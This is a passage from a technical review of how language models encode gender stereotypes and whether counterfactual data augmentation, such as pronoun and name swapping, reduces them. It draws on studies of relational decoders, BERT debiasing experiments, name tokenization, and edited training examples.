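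Taking decoders apart gives better evidence for the idea of a shared property. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, using the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 and 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. They combined the constant b from the decoder for capitals with the subject term βWs from the decoder for largest cities. The hybrid named 12 capitals correctly, as many as the intact decoder for capitals, whereas b alone named none. So b seems to determine the kind of answer, and Ws seems to supply information about the country that works for either question. A gender decoder may work in the same way, with b steering towards gender words and Ws supplying whatever the job's vector contains about gender. But this experiment used cities, and the study did not take a gender decoder apart.

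### Jobs lean female, people are female

Christ and colleagues added five relations about the gender of authors, scientists, athletes, actors and characters. The gender relations formed two groups, one for roles and one for names, and decoders from one group did not carry over to the other. The researchers had expected the new relations to join occupations, degrees and traits in one large gender group.

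All the gender relations are supposed to have "woman" or "man" as the answer, so a decoder that always gave "woman" should have scored about as well on scientists as on occupations. If the answer words really are the same throughout, the difference between the two scores means that the decoders use information about the subject rather than giving a constant answer.

But it also means that "gender" is not a single property that a linear map can extract from any word. The distinction between the two groups is reasonable, since Jane Austen's gender is a fact about a person, while "nurse" is only associated with women. A model may encode the two differently even though both lead to the word "woman". Pronouns usually refer to people, so if the two kinds of gender are largely separate, changing how a model handles pronouns might do little to change how strongly it associates nursing with women.

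Other evidence suggests that they overlap. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* built its gender direction from nine word pairs, such as "she" and "he", that included no first names. In Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier given only a name's position along this direction predicted the name's usual gender 75.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a classifier given the whole vector. The single direction did better than the whole vector in an older 7-billion-parameter OLMo model (80.6% against 76.6%) but worse in Mistral 7B. So first names share much of their gender coding with pronouns. Mentioning a nurse also moves a nearby name towards the female end, so jobs must have some connection to the same direction.

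### The stereotype may be in the job's vector

If one decoder can serve several relations, the information that distinguishes a nurse from a carpenter must come from their vectors. To test how far this holds in general, Rohweder and colleagues took the vector for a subject in the neutral prompt "… is known for" and measured how highly it ranked the model's answers to questions that were not in the prompt. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's decoder. Whether a linear decoder works therefore seems to depend largely on what the subject's vector already contains.

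Rohweder and colleagues left out occupations, degrees and traits because the prompt suits named things such as countries and people. They did include the gender of first names, where the decoder was 29 percentage points more faithful than the neutral prompt predicted, the largest gap in that direction. They attribute this to the decoder having only two answers to choose from, which lets it succeed by elimination. They also allow that a name might encode gender clearly without being "known for" it.

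Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, showed how such an arrangement can arise. They trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects, with up to 16 relations each. The vector for each subject came to contain all its attributes added together, and the rest of the network learned to select the one needed to answer each question. To check this, they froze the network, made up new facts and wrote them directly into the subjects' vectors. The frozen network answered many questions about the new facts correctly, so it had learned a general way to select attributes rather than just memorising the old facts.

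Real models show some of the same structure, though less cleanly. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear readouts on three models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using facts from a Wikipedia-based benchmark that each model got right. The readouts picked the right answer from the full vocabulary 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The tests covered facts such as where someone was born, not stereotypes.

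If stereotypes work like facts, the vector for "nurse" probably contains an association with women that a more general mechanism reads, rather than the model storing (nurse, has gender, woman) as a separate entry. The phrase "abstract relation" fits that mechanism because it works for jobs, degrees and traits alike, while the stereotype in the vector for "nurse" is more concrete. The stereotype need not lie along one direction, though, since neutral words still clustered by gender after projection removed a single gender direction from word embeddings.

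### Relations with no linear decoder

A linear map does not capture everything a model has learned. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers. The decoders for people's mothers and fathers reproduced only 14% and 7%. Just under half of the 47 relations had a decoder that matched the model for most subjects. The relations with the worst decoders tend to have hundreds of possible answers, most of them names.

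The bias relations all have short lists of possible answers. Stereotypes about which sports engineers play, how they talk or what they are called have many possible answers, so the gender decoder's success does not show that a model handles them linearly. A method that removes what linear decoders can read could leave these associations in place.

The decoders may also depend on the model and the wording of the question. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to reproduce all the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, which is a stricter test than matching its top word. For the tense of a sentence, the probe was almost exact in Llama 3.1 8B and clearly worse in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The effect of rewording the question varied, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had seen little change in the four relations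 for which they tried several wordings. Valer and colleagues also criticised averaging derivatives as crude and found linear structure that it missed. A low decoder score may therefore reflect a poor decoder rather than a lack of linear structure, and a high score may not carry over to another model. Christ and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for larger models or for models trained to follow instructions.

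### Stereotypes in word associations

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, found no consistency in the stereotypes that models express about jobs, traits and hobbies, although a shared gender property might lead one to expect it. They prompted Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for free associations, definitions, and categorical relations (such as synonyms and broader terms) for some 12,000 words. From each kind of response, they built a network that links every word to the words in the model's answers. They built matching networks for humans from a large word-association experiment and from WordNet, a dictionary-like database.

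To measure bias, they activated "woman" or "man" in a network, let the activation spread along the links for several steps, and compared how much of it reached each of 172 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "engineer", from each starting point. In the human networks, free associations were much more stereotyped than definitions or categorical relations on all four topics (traits, professions, home and career, and arts and sciences). The models showed no consistent link between the kind of network and the amount of bias. In Llama's definitions, professions as a whole leaned towards one gender and traits as a whole towards the other, regardless of the gender each word is stereotypically linked to.

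Christ and colleagues also found groups of interchangeable decoders in Llama 3.1 8B, so different models alone don't explain the contrast. But the two studies measured different things. The networks describe what a model writes when prompted, and they can link "woman" to "nurse" only through words that happened to appear in its answers. When asked for a categorical relation, the models also often gave a mere association, such as "table" as the opposite of "chair", which blurs the distinction the study set out to test. The result is therefore weak evidence against a shared gender property inside the model, but stronger evidence that such a property would not produce equally strong stereotypes on every topic.

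### What a pronoun swap could reach

None of these studies trained a model on swapped text, but their results suggest a way to test whether a swap worked. If a naive swap made "man" and "woman" equally likely for a nurse, the occupation-to-gender decoder would have no stereotype to reproduce, and the swap would pass that test.

But the swap leaves names unchanged, so the vector for "nurse" would still need a component that distinguishes it from "engineer" and relates it to "Mary". That could be much the same female component as before, no longer connected to "woman" and "she". A decoder from occupations to typical first names would better test whether the swap had removed it.

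Even when jobs, degrees and traits share a mechanism, correcting how the model reads gender in sentences about nurses does not necessarily correct how it reads gender from traits. The model must still read gender to continue "The woman said that" with "she", and the swapped text contains just as many sentences like that. The correction therefore probably has to happen in the vectors for individual jobs and traits rather than in the shared mechanism, and it may not reach those that rarely appear near a word on the swap list.

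The timing of the swap could also matter. Merullo and colleagues counted how often the subjects and objects of factual relations appeared together in the training data of OLMo models. These counts correlated with the causality of the decoders at 0.82. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a good decoder usually existed once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. For the most common relations, this had already happened by the first checkpoint they examined, after about 2% of training.

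They left out stereotypes because "pilot" does not determine "man" the way "France" determines "Paris", so the threshold may be different for jobs and genders. CDA also keeps every original sentence that links nurses with "she", so only competition from the added sentences that use "he" can weaken the stereotype. If a model links common jobs to a gender as early in training as it forms decoders for common facts, then a model that first sees swapped text during fine-tuning has to unlearn an association it has had for almost all of its training.

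## BERT trained on swapped text: does the effect reach names that were never swapped?

Training a model on swapped text from the start avoids the problem of unlearning. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, did this with BERT Large, whose 334 million parameters make it tiny by current standards. Such models learn in two stages (Webster, 2020, *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models*). In pre-training, a program masks words in a large body of text, and the model learns to predict them. In fine-tuning, the model learns a particular task, such as sorting biographies by occupation, from examples.

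Webster and colleagues applied plain CDA to Wikipedia before pre-training, using a 2018 list of gendered word pairs. Sentences with no listed word also appeared twice in the training text, unchanged. First names were not on the list, so "Maria" stayed "Maria" in both copies.

They also tried a version that needed less computation, training the finished public model for a while longer on the swapped sentences alone. This changed the scores more but sometimes went too far, so that the model linked jobs to the opposite gender from the one in the original text.

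### Four measures

Two of the measures test whether a fine-tuned model relies on stereotypes about jobs. The first uses coreference resolution on sentences that contain a pronoun and two people, one identified by occupation. For each occupation, the researchers measured how likely the model was to link "she" to that person, and correlated this likelihood with the percentage of women in the occupation in US labour statistics. A correlation (r) of zero means the model's choices do not follow the statistics.

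The second measure has the model rate how similar two sentences are. The researchers compared each of 276 sentences such as "A man is walking" with a sentence about a worker, such as "A nurse is walking", then did the same with "A woman is walking". A model without stereotypes should give both pairs the same rating. The score is again a correlation, this time between the difference in ratings and the percentage of women in the job. It shows whether the differences vary with that percentage, but not how large they are.

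The third measure uses Bias in Bios, a set of real biographies from the web. The model predicts each person's occupation from their biography. For every occupation, the researchers compared how often the model was right about women and about men. They plotted this gap against the percentage of women in the occupation and measured the slope of the best-fitting line. A slope of 0.29 means that the gap shifts by about 17 percentage points in women's favour between a job in which 20% of workers are women and one in which 80% are.

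The fourth measure, DisCo (short for "discovery of correlations"), needs no fine-tuning. It has 14 templates, including "PERSON studied BLANK at college". The researchers put in a name, let the model fill in the blank, and kept its three most likely words. They repeated this for every name on a list drawn from Social Security records, limited to names for which more than 80% of holders have the same gender. They used a chi-squared test to check whether each word came up significantly more often with one gender's names. Because some words would pass by chance when many are tested, they set a stricter threshold than usual. DisCo is the number of words that pass, averaged over the templates.

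Suppose there are 1,000 women's names and 1,000 men's names. "Law" is among the top three words for 610 of the women and 600 of the men, which could easily be chance. "Art" comes up for 400 women and 150 men, and "engineering" for 90 women and 260 men. These two differences are far too large to be chance, so if no other word differs, the template scores 2. These numbers are invented, but "art" and "music" were gendered subjects in the models the researchers tested. When they sorted the names into random groups instead of by gender, DisCo was never above 0.1.

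DisCo has the advantage that nobody has to decide in advance which words are stereotypes. But it counts words and ignores the size of each difference. If a treatment narrowed the gap for "art" from 400 against 150 to 300 against 200, "art" would still count in full. A DisCo score could therefore stay the same despite a partial improvement.

DisCo has two versions. One uses names, and the other uses phrases such as "the poetess", built from the same 2018 list that supplied the words to swap. Comparing them shows whether swapping also affects words that aren't on the list.

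### Terms improved and names did not

| BERT Large | Untreated | Swapped text | More dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference (r) | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Sentence similarity (r) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Biographies (slope) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| DisCo, terms | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Coreference accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Similarity accuracy | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
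| Biographies accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Training on swapped text almost eliminated the bias for terms on DisCo and in the similarity test, and accuracy hardly fell. The similarity score varied a lot across five fine-tuning runs (standard deviation 0.21), but it was clearly lower than before. Webster and colleagues noticed that the measures that improved most all depend on words from the swap list.

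The names score fell only from 3.4 to 3.1. Scores for the six untreated models ranged from 3.1 to 4.2 with no clear pattern, so the drop of 0.3 may not be a real effect. In ALBERT Large, a more compact relative of BERT, the names score rose from 3.1 to 3.7 after training on swapped text, even though the similarity correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.20. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had found the same pattern in word embeddings a year earlier.

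The swap did not help on the biographies either. The slope rose slightly, by less than its margin of error. The biographies still contained names and pronouns, so the model could relearn links between gender and occupation while it was trained on the task. Webster and colleagues warned against reading much into this result because some occupation labels are wrong. They also pointed out that a model could be equally accurate for men and women without ignoring gender, by accounting for differences in how people describe them.

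The treatment in the last column is increased dropout, which targets no particular words. Dropout is a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. The researchers raised BERT's dropout rates from 10% to 15% for attention, the mechanism by which one word in a sentence affects another, and to 20% for the other internal signals. They expected this to interrupt the links that attention builds between words. They then trained the public model for 100,000 more steps on unswapped Wikipedia text, which took three and a half hours, compared with 36 for training on swapped text from scratch. The names score fell to 0.7.

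Dropout's better result on indirect bias did not hold in ALBERT, which normally uses no dropout. Adding dropout there raised the names score from 3.1 to 3.9. Dropout also lowered BERT's coreference accuracy by five points. BERT's low names score with dropout may have little to do with gender, because if dropout makes a model rely less on the name, its top three words will be much the same for every name.

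### Swapping half the names

No list of words is complete, so Webster and colleagues tested whether a swap affects names that are not on the list. They took the public BERT Large and trained it for another 100,000 steps on text with added copies in which they had replaced first names beginning with A to M. They left names beginning with N to Z unchanged, along with terms such as "the poetess". In one version the replacement name had the same gender as the original, in another the opposite gender, and in a third a random gender.

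| DisCo score | Untreated | Same gender | Opposite gender | Random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A–M (swapped) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names N–Z (not swapped) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Terms (not swapped) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With random replacements, the score fell by 69% for swapped names, 20% for unswapped names, and 27% for terms. The researchers therefore claim that CDA can reduce correlations beyond those it targets. The text still links Tom to football, so the reduction for unswapped names must come from generalisation. The researchers suggest that the swap weakens the link between a sentence and the concept of gender, rather than its links to individual names.

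The same-gender version is a partial control, because replacing Anna with Barbara should not change any association with gender. Compared with it, random replacement lowered the score from 2.6 to 2.0 for the other names and from 1.3 to 0.8 for terms. Both changes are in the direction the claim predicts.

In the same table, the same-gender version cut the score for swapped names as much as the opposite-gender version did. Much of that drop therefore cannot come from balancing the genders. Perhaps the model learned to rely less on these names because a replacement name often doesn't fit the surname or nationality in the rest of the sentence.

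Random replacement should also have been weaker than opposite-gender replacement. If half the copies keep the original gender, three quarters of all the sentences do, counting the originals, compared with half under opposite-gender replacement. Yet the opposite-gender version lowered the score for unswapped names by only 0.2 and raised the score for terms. The study reports only one trained model per version, and a difference of 0.5 is well within the range of scores among untreated models. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the effect reaches unlisted names, but the effect on them is small and may depend on the replacement method.

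### After fine-tuning

A company that uses a model like BERT usually fine-tunes it on its own data, which may contain the same stereotypes. Webster and colleagues tracked results on the similarity test while fine-tuning BERT for that task. The correlation with job statistics rose as the untreated model learned the task but stayed lower in the models trained with swapped text or more dropout.

They also repeated the fine-tuning with more and more of BERT's 24 layers frozen, so that less of the model could change. The model trained on swapped text stayed as accurate as the public one throughout and had the lowest correlations. The dropout model became less accurate when most of its layers were frozen, which suggests that dropout had removed some useful information.

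So the benefit of the swap can survive fine-tuning. But the similarity test compares "man" with "woman", which are both on the swap list, and the researchers did not repeat the names test on the fine-tuned models. Their closest test of unlisted cues after fine-tuning used the biographies, where the swap made no difference.

### Some names are single tokens

An average over all the names from N to Z could also hide large differences between them. A common name is often a single token, while a rarer one consists of several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of "Emily", which can be one token, and "Emilee", which may be split into "Emi" and "lee".

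They checked almost half a million first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, against the tokenizers of 12 recent models. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. Among 7,469 fairly common names clearly linked to one gender and one racial or ethnic group, 49.8% of men's names and 25.7% of women's were a single token in at least one model. The share was 64.8% for white men's names and 12.1% for Black women's. Name frequency and length explain only part of these gaps. After adjusting for both, the odds of being a single token were still 3.4 times as high for men's names as for women's, and less than half as high for Black names as for white ones.

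To test whether this matters inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei matched 200 single-token names with 200 names of two or three tokens. The names in each pair were associated with the same gender and racial or ethnic group, and were similar in frequency and length. They gave three small models an identical file about each person, followed by "In one adjective, [name] seems". They then read off the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" and "lacking" at a middle layer, and weighted each probability by how positive or negative the adjective is.

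For a fellowship application, single-token names scored 0.131 higher on average, on a scale where "excellent" counts for 5 and "promising" for 0.94. The gaps for hiring, lending and medical concern were smaller. Most of the effect came from one model, Qwen3-4B, whose fellowship gap was 0.366, compared with 0.026 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.001 for Ministral 3B.

The gaps carried over to new names. Subtracting the average gap for one half of the pairs from the gaps in the other half reduced the fellowship gap from 0.131 to 0.004. This shows that the average is stable, but not that the gap for a particular pair can be predicted. At the model's output, the hiring gap had reversed to −0.100 and the fellowship gap was no longer distinguishable from zero, so a difference inside a model doesn't necessarily lead to the same difference in its output.

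Nayeem and Rafiei did not test BERT or swapping, and they do not claim that tokens cause the gaps, because they could not see how often each name appeared in the training data. But their results suggest why unlisted names might benefit unequally from a swap. A single-token name has its own vector, shaped by the sentences in which that name appears. A name made of several tokens shares those tokens with other words, so a swap that changes how a model treats "Emilee" might also affect other names that contain "lee". Splitting names by their first letter does not rule out this overlap. Finding out whether the overlap helps or harms the rarer names would require a test with separate results for single-token and multi-token names.

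### Letting a model write the swapped text

Newer versions of CDA use language models to improve the swapped text. Some stay close to the original method. For example, the model in the program by Görge and colleagues can choose a replacement only from a fixed list. For "young researcher", the candidates include "senior", "wrinkly" and "geezer".

In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) build the list automatically from a single pair, such as "she" and "he". They train a classifier to distinguish BERT's vectors for the two words, then use it to find other gendered words in Wikipedia. To find each word's partner, they use a second network to transform the word's vector so that only a few of its numbers encode gender. They replace those numbers with the average for the other gender, then reverse the transformation to get the partner's vector. The list includes pairs such as "soprano" and "tenor",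 and "beautiful" and "handsome". They add first names using the pairing method of Hall Maudslay and colleagues.

After swapping the words, they use one model to find words that look out of place and another to replace them. They then train a model on the corrected pairs of sentences to do the whole rewrite itself. Such a model can also change words that weren't on the list it learned from. An earlier generator that Tokpo and Calders built in 2023 changed "Mark" to "Helen" and "himself" to "herself", though neither original word was on its list.

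This effectively makes the list longer, which is useful, but it is different from a trained model generalising to words that nobody swapped. The bias results also do not show that a longer list helps. Tokpo and Calders trained BERT on deliberately unbalanced data to sort biographies into male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. The difference in true positive rate between men and women was 0.133 with the original text, 0.055 with ordinary swapping that included names, and 0.057 with the automatic list. It was slightly smaller, at 0.044, when they corrected the errors but kept the handmade list. They give examples of unlisted words that the rewriting model handled correctly, but they did not measure bias on unlisted words separately. Their automatic list also leaves out any word that BERT splits into several tokens.

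Swapping pronouns can reduce bias more than adding more natural-sounding text written by a language model. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a classifier was 7.2 percentage points more accurate on sentences about men than on sentences about women. Adding the model-written text reduced the gap to 1.9 points, while swapping pronouns reduced it to 0.7.

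The main advantage of model-written text may be fluency. In their Context-CDA method, Parihar and colleagues use Llama 3 8B to rewrite the text. The smaller model that will be trained on this text then helps filter it, and they drop the 30% of sentences whose meaning it is least certain about. The table compares the results with those of plain CDA. The two bias scores are the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

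| Model and training | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| BERT, plain CDA | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, plain CDA | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

Context-CDA avoids most of the drop in language score that plain CDA caused. Its advantage on bias is much smaller. CrowS-Pairs has 262 pairs of sentences about gender, so the difference between the two methods on BERT amounts to four pairs, and on GPT-2 plain CDA was slightly better. After further fine-tuning on biographies, the two methods performed about equally well. Unlike Görge and colleagues, Parihar and colleagues did not report a control trained on the same text without swapping, so ordinary fine-tuning may account for some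 of the improvement.

Neither benchmark score separates listed from unlisted words. When Parihar and colleagues examined GPT-2's most likely next words, they counted only those on a list of about 200 gendered terms, so they would have missed any remaining link between engineers and either football or the name Tom.

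## Edited sentiment and inference examples: does training on edits generalise?

Researchers outside the study of social bias have tested more directly whether training on edited examples changes how a model treats features that nobody edited. Some edits change the correct label, as when replacing "a wonderful film" with "a dreadful film" makes a positive review negative. Other edits should preserve the label, such as changing the director's name from John to Mary. Swapping gendered words normally preserves the label too. The two kinds of edit have nearly opposite effects on how a model treats the rest of the text.

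### A toy model of editing

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied label-changing edits in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In their example, the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and the second, which follows from it, says two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence creates a contradiction. Every other word in that sentence now appears once with each label, so a simple classifier trained on the pair learns that only the verb matters. It will miss the contradiction created by changing "two" to "three" instead.

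They formalised this with a linear model. In a simplified version, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and three features: the verb, the number word, and the length of the sentence. Length happens to track the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Each feature equals y times a fixed strength m, plus random noise with a variance of one. Fitting the label by least squares gives each feature j the weight

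w_j = m_j / (1 + m_verb² + m_number² + m_length²)

Length gets a weight just as the other two do, because nothing in the data marks it as misleading.

Now add a copy of every example with the verb edited and the label reversed. The verb still agrees with the label in the copy. The number word and the length have not changed, so they agree with the label in the original and disagree in the copy, and their correlation with the label falls to zero. The new weights are

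w_verb = m_verb / (1 + m_verb²), w_number = 0, w_length = 0

The model has stopped using length without anyone having to identify it as a problem, which is the main appeal of label-changing edits. But it has also stopped using the number word, which was a valid feature.

Whether this is worth it depends on how much of the valid signal the verb carries. Suppose the squared strengths of the verb and the number word add up to one, length also has a strength of one, and length becomes pure noise in the test. The formulas then imply that a model trained without edits is right 76% of the time. Editing both valid features together raises this to 84%, but editing only a verb that carries a quarter of the valid signal lowers it to 69%. Editing only the verb helps if it carries more than half the signal. Joshi and He, who compared squared errors, put this threshold at about 77%, but their proof leaves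 out a term. Including that term gives half on their measure too.

The same formula shows what a label-preserving edit does. Suppose a classifier predicts whether an employer hired someone from three features, each with a strength of one: experience, a pronoun and an interest in football. Each feature starts with a weight of 1/4. Adding copies of the examples with the pronoun reversed and the decision unchanged reduces the pronoun's weight to zero and raises the other two to 1/3, so the classifier relies more on football as well as on experience. A gender swap removes only the weight on the features it changes, unlike a label-changing edit, which removes the weight on every feature left unchanged.

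### Edits of the same type and of unseen types

Joshi and He tested whether real models behave like this by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, on inference examples that crowd workers had minimally edited to change the label. They sorted the edits by type and trained on one type at a time, using 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each type of edit.

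| Trained on | Replaced words | Inserted words | Replaced phrases | Numbers | Negation | Deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words raised accuracy on replaced words by 4.5 points but lowered it on the other five types of edit. Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions and on deletions, which are roughly insertions in reverse, but lowered it by 14 points on negation, where the test had only 80 examples. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because phrase replacement covers many kinds of change.

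The damage largely disappeared when edits made up a smaller part of the data. In a larger training set of 7,000 examples, 10% were edited. Models trained on replaced words in that set still gained 3.6 points on replaced words, and they scored within about a point of the comparison model on every type of edit they hadn't seen. The toy model predicts something like this, because most of the number word's correlation with the label survives if a tenth of the examples contradict it and the rest support it. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, where edits made up about 7% of the training set, edits often helped with unseen types. For example, training on replaced words raised accuracy on number edits from 61.0% to 70.8%.

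Edits can also introduce shortcuts. Crowd workers often created a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", which strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. On examples that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was lower after training on edited data (55.7%) than on ordinary data (63.3%).

### Unlearning a shortcut without learning the right rule

In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) looked at what a model does once a shortcut stops working. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers. The correct label depended on a "strong" feature, such as whether the same number appeared twice in a row. In the initial training data, the number 2 appeared exactly when the strong feature was present, so a network could succeed just by looking for a 2.

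The researchers then added counterexamples that contained a 2 but not the strong feature. In a regression over 1,191 trained networks, adding more of these counterexamples was associated with better accuracy on similar cases (a standardised coefficient of 0.37) but made no clear difference on sequences with the strong feature and no 2 (0.03). Adding examples of this second kind did improve accuracy on them, but such examples are often hard to produce for real language. The network learned the strong feature even from very skewed data if the feature was easy to detect, but if it was hard to detect, the network could stop relying on the 2 without reliably learning the correct rule.

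A sentence with a male nurse is like the first sort of counterexample. The result is less discouraging for bias than it sounds, because there may be no better rule for guessing a nurse's gender, and unlearning the shortcut may be enough. More worryingly, the networks seemed to switch from one shortcut to another when counterexamples made up about 1% of the data or less. A model that stops using pronouns could likewise start using names or hobbies.

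### Edited data against more ordinary data

Editing examples takes work, so a fair comparison is with the same amount of new, unedited data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 inference examples made up of 1,700 originals and their edited versions. They trained a second model on 8,300 unedited examples and a third on only the 1,700 originals, then tested all three on text from other genres.

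The edited versions improved on the originals alone but did no better than the same number of ordinary examples. On a test that added an irrelevant phrase containing "not" to every sentence, the edited data did worse than both the originals alone and the ordinary examples. One likely reason is that an edited sentence repeats most of its original, so the data is less varied. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

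These experiments are now dated, and Joshi and He had already found a hint that stronger models would benefit less from edited data. On text from other genres, BERT scored about the same after training on edited data (60.2%) as on ordinary data (59.7%), while RoBERTa, the stronger model, scored worse (70.0% against 73.8%).

### What has been found since

In the closest recent repeat, *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three large language models, with up to 70 billion parameters, edit examples in six languages. They then trained a smaller model, a multilingual version of BERT, on the results. The gains were mixed, which the researchers blame on flaws in the edits. Even the largest model's English inference edits changed BERT's answer only 51% of the time, compared with 87% for its edits to the topic of a sentence.

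*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train a chat model to give better ones. Reward models often favour answers for irrelevant reasons, such as length or formatting. The researchers had a language model list what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of those respects. They also paired existing answers with an unrelated question and labelled the answers a tie. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by up to 5.4%. They never edited length or formatting directly, and they argue that editing the real qualities is mostly enough to reduce reliance on irrelevant ones. The toy model suggests why this can work and why the list of qualities has to be fairly complete.

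A third study, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025), tested label-preserving edits on Qwen2.5-3B, which has about nine times as many parameters as BERT Large but is still small by current standards. It used logic puzzles whose answers depend only on the stated rules. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved every puzzle that agreed with common sense but only 58% of those with the terms rearranged to contradict it, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning on puzzles with random letters in place of the terms raised accuracy on the rearranged puzzles to 91.5% and lowered it slightly on the common-sense ones, to 99.25%. However, the researchers also replaced the terms in the test puzzles, so the model may have kept all its old associations but had no familiar words to trigger them.

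### Swapping entities so that a model reads the text

Entity swapping has had a clear success in question answering. A model that is asked whom the United States fought in the First World War may answer "Germany" from memory, even if the passage it is given names another country. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in each passage with another entity of the same type. If the edited passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan, the correct answer became "Taiwan". This makes the name swap a label-changing edit.

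When a model gave either the old or the new answer, it gave the old one 27.1% of the time on questions whose answers also occurred in the training data. Adding swapped examples cut this to 1.9%. Accuracy on unedited questions also improved, even for answers that had never occurred in training (from 32.9% to 40.0%). On the training questions it fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, as one would expect of a model that relies less on memory. The effect therefore extended to entities that were not among the training answers.

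The same idea has worked less well in relation extraction, where a model names the relation between two entities in a sentence, such as employer and employee. Models for this task clearly rely on names. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023) replaced the names in a standard test, and a leading model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.7 to 45.0. This is close to a worst case, because new names were drawn up to 200 times for sentences the model still got right.

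But in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, by Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), training on swapped names lowered a similar model's score from 71.1 to 66.6 on the original names and from 63.8 to 60.3 on replaced ones. They argue that a model needs some information about the original entity, which could explain the first drop but hardly the second. Their own method, which blurs the vectors for names instead of swapping the names, scored 66.5 on the replaced names.

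### When the relation is the fault

In these tasks, the model should learn the relation between entities rather than use a particular entity as a shortcut. Once "Germany" is no longer a reliable guess, the model has to work out from the passage who was at war with whom. But in a stereotype such as (nurse, has gender, woman), the relation itself is the problem. Swapping names in text about nurses might therefore strengthen the stereotype, because a model that relies less on who the nurse is could rely more on the general association between nursing and women.

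This worry is justified for swaps within one gender, such as Anna to Barbara. These swaps make the particular name less useful for prediction but leave its gender just as useful.

Replacing "she" with "he" is different because it changes the relation. The swap replaces "woman", which is the object of the stereotype just as "Germany" is the object of (United States, fought, Germany). The success in question answering is encouraging in this respect. *CoBA* (2025) goes further by having a language model convert text into such triples, change them and write new text from the result. Gender bias is one of its targets.

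The comparison also assumes that a model handles a relation separately from the words that express it, which is only partly true even of current models. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) gave models family puzzles in ordinary English and in a version that used invented words, such as "wug" for siblings, and defined them. When Gemma 4 26B had to answer immediately, it solved 96.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 70.2% of those with invented words. The stronger Qwen3.8-Max solved 98.4% and 93.0%. With up to 512 tokens of reasoning, Gemma's gap almost closed. If stereotypes depend on wording in a similar way, a model could lose a stereotype in the phrasing that the swap covers but keep it in other phrasings.

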